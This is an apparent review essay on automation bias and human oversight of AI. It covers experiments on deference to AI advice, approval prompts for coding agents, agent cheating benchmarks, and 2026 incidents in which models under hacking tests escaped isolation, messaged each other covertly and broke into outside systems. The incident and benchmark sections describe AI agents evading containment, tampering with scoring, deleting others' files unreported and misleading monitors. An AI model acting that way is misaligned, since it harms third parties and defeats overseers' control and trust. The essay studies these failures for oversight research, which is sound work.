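T is 1 if nobody can do the task without checking, and 0 if a person can do it by copying the verdict. h is the probability that someone checks by choice. It falls as the AI seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and rises with people's confidence in their own judgment. Suppose a user checks 40% of claims at a perceived reliability of 0.80 and 10% at 0.96, and 20 correct verdicts raise perceived reliability from the first level to the second. The user's checking would then fall by three-quarters in a task that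 allows copying, but the user would still check every claim in a task that doesn't.

Trattner gives a "flip" question as an example of a task that people can't do by copying. People see several changes to how the researchers obtained the evidence and pick the one that would change the right response. For the sports drink, the answer is to run the trial in adults who don't exercise regularly. People can't work out which change to pick just from knowing that the AI considers the evidence insufficient.

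Each check strengthens the user's memory of the rule. The strength A of a rule at time t is:

A(t) = ln[e^β + Σ wⱼ × (t − tⱼ)^(−dⱼ)]

The term β is how well the person knew the rule before practice, and the sum adds up what remains of each occasion j on which the person met the rule. The weight w is 1 if the person checked and a small fraction, ε, if they only read the explanation. Each occasion's contribution fades with time at a rate set by d. If d were 0.5, a check would contribute half its weight after four units of time and a tenth after 100. Trattner makes d larger when the rule is already strong, so several checks in quick succession fade faster than the same checks spread over weeks. The stronger a rule is, the more likely a person is to recognise months later that it applies to a new claim.

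Trattner simulated people who practised on 24 claims and judged new ones alone 90 days later. The table shows how often they checked on average. It also shows their median gain in later accuracy over people who could copy the verdicts of an AI that was always right.

| AI's record | Can users copy its verdicts? | Claims checked | Gain in later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, and users know it | Yes | 16% | – |
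| Always right, but users hear that it errs | Yes | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Errs as often as users hear | Yes | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Any of these | No | 100% | 5.8 points |

These figures follow from the model's assumptions. Trattner collected no data, and nobody has yet tested the theory on people. The theory makes the unusual but testable prediction that telling people an AI errs should improve their later judgment if they can copy its verdicts, but make no difference if the task forces them to check. The main rival view is that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly, which would help them even when the task forces a check. In the simulations, that extra benefit was typically only about 0.5 to 1.5 points, and Trattner estimates that ruling out even a two-point difference would take about 530 people per group.

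The part about warnings may be wrong, because in the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a warning alone helped students far less than seeing the aid fail. Trattner himself calls the benefit of a stated error rate the riskiest of his predictions about what would help people.

The theory could also apply to safeguards. A filter that removes most wrong verdicts raises the share of the remaining verdicts that are right, so users would think the AI more reliable, check less and learn less. But Trattner limits the theory to practice where a correct explanation follows every claim, and leaves out everyday oversight and skills people already have. Trattner therefore describes how people might fail to learn to judge, much as Yamagishi did, but does not predict whether people with experience get worse at it.

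### Ways to keep people checking

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways an interface can make people think before they see an AI's answer. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

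When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time and followed the suggestion 64% of the time. With the three designs that encouraged them to think first, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time and followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so the designs reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit can't be credited to deciding first in particular. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did equally well with and without these designs.

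Buçinca and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong advice when using the interfaces they trusted and liked less, so companies may hesitate to adopt those interfaces. The study measured decisions made while the AI was present. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may not teach people much. Trattner describes later experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), also about nutrition, in which people who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right, but people did learn from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation.

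The evidence for hints is stronger, because Bastani and colleagues assigned them at random and later tested pupils without AI. But the hint-giving chatbot avoided the harm without raising exam grades. In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fake news on their own later (r = .29) and slightly worse while talking to it (r = −.18, which could be chance). The researchers examined many such conversational habits and did not assign any of them, so the link may not be causal.

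Explaining one's own reasoning may help too. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI help improved people's play in a game scored in discs but gave no reliable advantage once it was removed. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages to the AI later held about 1.8 more discs per game than people who had never had help. Players who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (ρ = −.31). They may have been copying its moves, although it is also possible that weaker players took more of its advice.

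If Trattner is right, the most direct remedy would be tasks that nobody can do by copying, but so far these have worked only in his simulations. Someone must also know in advance which change to the evidence matters. A teacher can prepare such questions for a training course, but someone checking an AI's answer at work usually doesn't have the solution.

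## People as the last check on AI agents, 2024 to 2026

People who check an AI's work rarely have an answer key, but they often have a second AI to help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how this help affects their judgments. The team, led from Sampura Research with co-authors at Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many were questions an overseer might face, such as whether an AI was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Some people answered alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short reason. A third group worked through a task that Google's model Gemini had split into steps, with Gemini's answers filled in wherever its confidence was high.

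Three people answered each question under each arrangement, and their most common answer counted. That answer was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates, and 64.5% with Gemini's steps. Accuracy changed a lot on the questions that the AI itself got wrong, which these averages don't show.

| Arrangement | Right where the AI is right | Right where the AI is wrong | d′ | c |
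|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 0.38 | −0.53 |
| With Sonnet's candidates | 84% | 20.6% | 0.16 | −0.90 |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 0.41 | −0.56 |
| With Gemini's steps | 89% | 21.8% | 0.45 | −1.01 |

The last two columns are rough because they count every wrong answer as acceptance of the AI's error. People can also make different errors from the AI's, and those working alone never saw its answer.

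With Gemini's steps, people caught far fewer errors, but their ability to tell correct from incorrect output (d′) hardly changed. They had become readier to agree, as in the used-car experiment. Sonnet's candidates seem to have also made people worse at telling correct from incorrect output. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. If they had only become readier to agree, it would have fallen to about 27%. Readiness to agree therefore seems to explain a little over half of the fall, and poorer discrimination the rest.

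Part of that poorer discrimination may come from the study's design. The assistants could not search the web, while the models used for comparison could on two sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, Sonnet's candidates lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, enough to lower the overall figure by about two points. Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused all of the differences. They didn't take the help away to test whether people's own judgment had suffered.

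When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of the three candidates was right, only 11% of the people who picked a candidate on questions about lying picked the right one, which is worse than chance. This result is harder to attribute to deference, because the researchers hid Sonnet's ranking and shuffled the order, so people couldn't have been following it. The wrong answer, or the reason given for it, must itself have appealed to them.

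People are useful as a check mainly when they make different mistakes from the AI. Working alone, they were right on 12.7% of all the questions while Sonnet was wrong, and their errors overlapped less with Sonnet's or Gemini's than the two models' errors did with each other. Help from the AI removed much of this advantage. People recognised 89.7% of a set of unsafe plans as unsafe when working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's steps.

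AI help can also make checking better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded. It found that those with an AI assistant made 62% fewer errors about one of the legal requirements and worked 24% to 34% faster. However, they were checking other people's paperwork, not the AI's own answers.

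Noticing an error is only part of catching it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

### How programmers lose a hidden defect

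In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python programs with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code and the participants reviewed it. Participants had to get each program through automatic checks before handing it in, and the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions. In two of each participant's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks did not expose.

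One program added up a member's charges but didn't subtract refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions wouldn't reveal this defect. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero, but would still have to realise that it should be zero and correct the code. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 usable tasks with a hidden defect.

| Where the task ended | Tasks |
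|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures involved no checking beyond what the rules required. In the other 37, a log that counted tests and messages would have shown active oversight. In the largest group of failures, participants did something that looked like checking but could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to check its own code.

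Skill and effort both mattered. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, and one explained that the tasks "felt low stakes". Someone in a hurry may be willing to do only a general check.

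Many participants seem able to do better with feedback. After the first three tasks, they saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. The spacecraft students who started looking again after one missed alarm showed similarly quick improvement, but here practice with the tasks may also have helped.

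The extra care may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task where the automatic checks had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people saw the second sequence, so this is weak evidence.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that worked without the automatic checks, so they can't say whether seeing a program pass them made people less careful. One participant did report assuming the solution was correct once the tests and the checks passed.

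### Approval prompts and experienced users

A coding agent can also ask permission before it acts, as Anthropic's Claude Code long did by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, and it published the figure to argue for replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check called auto mode.

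The figure can't show that by itself, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect judge would still approve 99.9% of all commands. Plans are a more telling comparison. When Claude presents a plan for a piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. They evidently will say no when the question is worth their attention, although many of those refusals may be about taste rather than danger.

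Anthropic also ran an experiment in which refusal was known to be the right answer. Its research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate is very low, even for people working in an artificial environment with less to lose than they would have on their own machines.

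Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but it could also arise because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic gives no matching figures for harmless commands, so it is unclear whether the testers had stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones or had only become more willing to approve commands.

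The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or 5%, and 15% of the commands that it blocked. If people's misses were unrelated to auto mode's, the two rates should be about equal. The dangerous commands that get past a good filter seem to be the ones people are least likely to catch, though testers who had known about the filter might have behaved differently. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands.

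By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

*Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users step in when something looks wrong.

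Perhaps they do, but a person who no longer approves each step has few ways to stop the agent except interrupting it. Nobody has compared the interruptions with a record of when the agent was going wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted in The Greek Courier, 2026) also warns that some users may simply have changed a default setting they never liked. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used AI agents were no better at finding hidden defects than people who seldom did, though knowing how to program did help. So experienced users clearly check fewer individual actions, but there is no good evidence yet that they check better.

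Requiring a person to stop and review an AI's work doesn't guarantee careful judgment either. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built an AI system for reviewing scientific literature that halts at several points until the researcher approves its work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking.

### What staff saw before the incidents of 2026

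At companies that build AI models, the last check is the staff who watch the models during tests. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real outside systems. The tests measured hacking ability, so staff had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. The staff relied on the test environment being sealed off from the internet.

At OpenAI, isolation failed because the models worked around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe what staff saw beforehand. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared internal service, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the same kind of messaging, which they traced to a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the test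 did not need to stop.

On July 5, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They removed the agents' access and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. On July 8, agents were on the internet again. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20.

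Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Two different things went wrong. In June, staff saw the messaging and judged it tolerable. In July, the leaders of the response did not realize how important it was, although another team had seen it in May.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models that they had no access. Neither company noticed. The earliest incident dates from January, but Anthropic found it only later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic writes that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It monitored some high-risk tests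 as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a proper search on July 23. Staff found suspicious records that day and three incidents the next. This speed suggests that they could still recognise the evidence but had not looked for it until they believed containment could fail.

Understanding the incidents took longer. In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic withdrew this reading. The reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence against it, and the company said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote. In a later test, one of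 its newer automatic monitors made a similar mistake and would have missed the most worrying incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real system was at risk.

### Whether the safeguard caused the misreading

Anthropic staff relied on the test environment being sealed, which explains a good deal of what happened. They had less reason to watch every test as it ran if they thought no test could reach anything real. But checking less for that reason does not show that anyone's judgment had weakened. The misunderstanding with the partner would have opened the environment however alert the staff were, though closer monitoring might have caught the problem sooner.

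The case is weaker at OpenAI, where staff did look. Their conclusion could have several ordinary causes. One is that hacking tests produce suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose staff thought there was a 5% chance that a test had gone wrong, and that an alert would follow in 90% of such cases but also in 60% of harmless ones. The alert should then raise their estimate only to about 7%. Responders had also seen messages between agents that were meant to work separately, which were much better evidence of a problem, but they may have had no earlier case to help them interpret those messages.

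Information also did not pass between teams. Leaders who don't know what another team saw in May can misread events in July without trusting any safeguard too much. Time pressure may also have contributed, but the published account doesn't give enough detail to tell. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticises OpenAI's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI, but its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope.

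The volume of work is another rival explanation. Anthropic says it was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. Automatic monitors flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. Reviewers who have seen many false alarms may well become more likely to dismiss the next one, even if they aren't relying on another safeguard.

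The investigators also had too much to read, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long records of agents at work, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune adds that OpenAI plans to rely more on AI monitors to prevent another incident, so Shapiro's question of who guards the guardians also applies to these monitors.

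Together, the incidents are good evidence that people watch less closely when they trust a safeguard. They provide little evidence that safeguards make people worse at interpreting what they see, because no one had tested how well these staff could do this beforehand.

### A legal duty to know about automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias. The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will now take effect on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

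When Skitka and her colleagues taught people about automation bias, only one of its two kinds of error became less common. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the Act makes suppliers mainly responsible for overseers' awareness of the bias, although the setting in which people use a system also causes it. For example, a hospital or employer, not the supplier, decides how many cases each overseer must review in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias instead of requiring only awareness of it.

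Laux had gone further in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), proposing to design oversight on the assumption that human overseers will sometimes fail. He starts from the finding that they are unreliable, because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. His model is democratic government, which doesn't depend on finding officials who deserve complete trust. His six principles are that overseers should justify their decisions, hold their mandates for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently.

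The experiments give these principles uneven support. Collective decisions look doubtful, at least in their simplest form, because pairs in Skitka's flight simulator missed about as many events as individuals did. A second reviewer is more useful when working separately and judging the case before seeing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which supports limited mandates if fatigue was the reason, but reviewers would then have to rotate within hours rather than every few years.

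Requiring reviewers to give reasons might help with the most common failure in the programming experiment. A reviewer who had to name the test that would have exposed a defect could not rely on rerunning the example. But the reasons might also become paperwork of the kind Power found in British audits.

An organisation could find out which of these arrangements works by planting errors in the cases its reviewers check, as Anthropic's vendor did with the dangerous commands. It would also have to count how often reviewers reject sound work.

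## Whether people can judge an AI's trustworthiness at all: the dispute from 2023 to 2026

Sceptics can argue that if people have never been able to tell a trustworthy AI from an untrustworthy one, safeguards can't have eroded that ability. Safeguards would only have replaced guesses, as deposit insurance may have done for savers who had never read a balance sheet. Similarly, an organisation that plants errors in the work its reviewers check may discover that the reviewers never had much skill at finding them.

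### Reading an AI's manner

People judge one another partly by small signs. Most people get nervous when they lie and struggle to act normally, and humans may have evolved to notice this by living among other humans. AI systems don't share that history, and nothing in a language model makes it show such signs when its answer is false.

Developers also train models to write like people and to give answers people approve of. This training can reward a warm, confident manner whether or not the answer is right. One result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

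Exam results are also harder to interpret for an AI than for a person. A client can infer a lot from a lawyer having passed the bar exam, because people who can answer the questions can usually do related work. A pass is weaker evidence for an AI, whose abilities may not go together in the same way. For example, some systems that recognise images very well mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see.

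The absence of the usual signs of lying in an AI may matter least, because people detect other people's lies only slightly better than chance. Training is a bigger problem because it could make an AI's manner misleading, not just uninformative.

In *AI and Trust* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing someone's character, from social trust, which lets people rely on strangers because laws and security technologies make those strangers behave predictably. His social trust is close to what Yamagishi called assurance. Schneier argues that people often confuse the two kinds of trust and treat companies as friends when they are services. He expects AI to make this worse because people will talk to it in ordinary language, tell it intimate things and often have no alternative to using it.

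Schneier calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while also working for their owners. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it suits the traveller or because the hotel paid the chatbot's developer, and the conversation could be equally pleasant either way. He therefore wants governments to require transparency, set security standards and penalise the people and companies behind untrustworthy AI. He sees not having to judge as a benefit of good law, because people who can count on reliable dealings can ignore the details.

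But Schneier himself says that enforcement requires the ability to recognise when companies break the law, so somebody still has to judge. And even if people can't judge an AI's trustworthiness today, safeguards could keep them from learning to. Yamagishi thought assurance had this effect on people who seldom dealt with strangers.

### Judging by record

The homeowner who hired a builder on reputation relied on his frank answers and on knowing that two neighbours liked their roofs. Someone who uses an AI can likewise judge it without any insight into its manner, by keeping track of how often it is right, learning which tasks it does badly, and looking again when the developer releases a new version.

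Schlicker and colleagues adapted their trustworthiness assessment model from psychologists' accounts of how people judge each other's personalities. The model gives four conditions for an accurate assessment, and a failure of any one can make the assessment inaccurate. The last column of the table applies the model to safeguards, which goes beyond what Schlicker and colleagues wrote.

| Condition | How it can fail | What a safeguard might do |
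|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the cue goes with actual trustworthiness | People trust a humanlike design, which any system could have | A careless certifier awards its seal to bad systems |
| Availability: the user can get at the cue | The developer doesn't disclose the training data | A filter removes the errors that would reveal a weakness |
| Detection: the user notices the cue | Important information is behind an inconspicuous link | The user feels safe and stops looking |
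| Utilisation: the user interprets and weighs the cue properly | A few personal experiences outweigh large-scale tests | The user gets no practice at interpreting errors |

Only the last row clearly describes a loss of ability. Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish accurate assessments from justified ones. Someone who uses every available cue well can still be wrong about a system if the cue that would have revealed its weakness was missing.

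In this model, trustworthiness also depends on what the user needs. A diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who would do better. Two patients might also both want a system that classifies skin cancer correctly 90% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets that standard only for a patient with light skin. Neither patient could learn this from the system's overall accuracy alone.

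Most users can't test a system thoroughly, so they depend on cues from other people's assessments, such as a coworker's recommendation or a certificate. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. These cues save effort, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them, and they can be mistaken, fraudulent or out of date. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that some, such as performance figures, could have an expiry date.

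### Whether people learn from an assistant's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues reported four experiments on whether people can learn how reliable an assistant is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). In the third, 420 students at an American university (after exclusions) answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. About half then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The others saw only a one-line hint.

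In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the rest never did. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against a correct answer, which students had given with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how many students it talked out of the right answer.

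| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

After four conversations with feedback, most students had learned to discount an assistant that was always wrong. So people can judge an AI by its record, at least when the record is this extreme and somebody shows it to them. Without feedback, students showed no measurable learning, since the difference in the bottom row could be due to chance.

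The students without feedback caught some of the assistant's errors. During the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. Yet students who had just resisted several bad arguments were no warier of the assistant in the fifth conversation. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent but didn't use this to judge the assistant itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

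The students had learned to trust an assistant that had been right four times, so 67% of them followed it when it suddenly gave bad advice. Something similar would happen to users of a filtered AI if the filter failed. Still, deferring to an assistant with a perfect record was a sensible bet, because about 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the students' judgment was justified but inaccurate.

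The first experiment, with 123 students who all got feedback, ended with a question each student was unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of the students, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. In a survey afterwards, the students who had used the inaccurate assistant rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. They had seen its record but apparently found its argument hard to resist when they had no firm answer.

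Participants also couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. When asked whether it had made mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, they rated the two explanations about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). This matters for Schneier's double agents because users can roughly estimate from an adviser's past errors how often it will be wrong, but if they mistake deliberate steering for error, they may not expect it to get worse when more money is at stake.

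A fourth experiment, with GPT-5 and human advisers, partly supports the sceptics' point about human signs. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, while the AI did so 78% and 63% of the time. People seem to have seen through false arguments more easily when they came from other people, even in a text chat without faces or voices, although the larger gap between true and false answers for human advisers could be due to chance. The sceptics are also right to worry about manner, since flattery was associated with successful persuasion in conversations where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

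None of the students earned more for being right, and five short conversations are a small sample of how anyone uses an AI. Few real assistants are always wrong, so differences between them would be harder to learn. Quick, authoritative feedback is also rare outside a laboratory. Someone who takes an AI's career advice may wait years for the result, and even then other causes will make it hard to tell what the advice contributed.

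### Guidance that was right half the time

Pearson, Dror and colleagues tested a less extreme adviser in a 2026 experiment, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, each with a prediction supposedly from an AI or from humans. The prediction was right for exactly half the faces. Participants didn't know this, and got no feedback after three practice faces.

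On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was useful. But people who ignored the predictions would also agree more often with the right ones, because they can recognise some of the faces themselves. In an earlier study, people without guidance were right 67% of the time. At that rate, they would agree with about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones.

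The guidance therefore seems to have raised agreement by about four faces in each case. It shifted participants' response criterion but hardly changed their sensitivity (d′), which was about 0.9 with or without guidance. Accuracy was 66%, compared with 67% in the earlier study. Participants could judge the faces to some extent, but the results provide no evidence that they could judge the guidance separately. Attributing the guidance to an AI rather than to people made no significant difference.

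Among people who thought the guidance came from an AI, those with fewer negative feelings about AI had a lower d′. Pearson and colleagues found no such effect in the group with human guidance, but a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ.

People also relied on general beliefs in a study that asked them to rank supplies for surviving on the Moon and let them consult an AI's recommendations. They had no reliable way to check the advice, so they had little to judge it by except their opinions of the AI and of themselves. Grawitch reports in *The Judgment Problem Behind AI* that people who thought the AI trustworthy were more likely to use its advice, whether it was good or bad. People who considered themselves knowledgeable were more likely to ignore it, but their supposed expertise was unrelated to how well they did.

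### Large differences that users can't easily see

AI systems differ in how trustworthy they are, so it matters whether people can tell them apart. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes the test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries to get a task done. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

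The 20 models in the test cheated in between 0.8% and 62.8% of their runs. The next table gives some of the results. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The last two columns show the calculated chance that someone who gives a model 20 tasks will notice it cheating at least once, if it cheats as often as it did in the test.

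| Model | Runs with cheating | User notices every cheat | User notices one cheat in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% | 2% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% | 8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% | 15% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 98% | 31% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% | 65% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% | 73% |

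A user who caught every cheat would soon identify the worst models. Someone who caught one in ten would have a 27% chance of seeing no cheating in 20 tasks from even the worst model. Telling the better models apart takes more checking. Over 200 carefully checked tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about twice and Claude Fable 5.2 about eight times. A large company could check that many, but few individuals could. The developer's name is only a rough guide. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but the cheating rates of Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%.

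Users also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI also found that the models did not reliably report it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

Successful results can also be misleading. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a check of 1,518 records of models attempting cybersecurity problems. With ordinary instructions, the 22 models passed 41.5% of the problems on average but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up published solutions. Anyone who judged the models by their passes would have overestimated their rate of legitimate solutions by more than half. Professional auditors had earlier found much lower rates of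 cheating in similar tests, so even experts can miss much of it.

### Safeguards that provide a record

Judging an AI by its record therefore often depends on outside testers, which complicates the idea that safeguards and judgment compete. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the feedback was an outside check, and when an assistant had always been wrong, students with this feedback followed its bad advice less than half as often as students without it. A published cheating rate could help in a similar way. It is more useful to a buyer than a seal because the buyer can compare 4.1% with 18.6% and decide whether the difference matters for the job.

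Testers are guardians in Shapiro's sense, so users still have to decide whether to believe them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents users from checking the test. According to InternetUA, most public safety data come from developers' own evaluations, so an independent tester at least gives people something to compare them with. The tester's figures will still go out of date as developers release new models, and they can't show how an agent behaves on a user's own work.

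Safeguards inside a product could provide part of that local record. In the earlier example, an AI gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and a filter silently blocks 15 of the wrong ones, which may leave the user thinking that the AI is right about 94% of the time. If the filter also reported what it blocked and why, the user would know that the AI alone is right only 80% of the time, and would have 15 examples of how it goes wrong. The user would be just as well protected, and would know much better what to expect if the filter failed.
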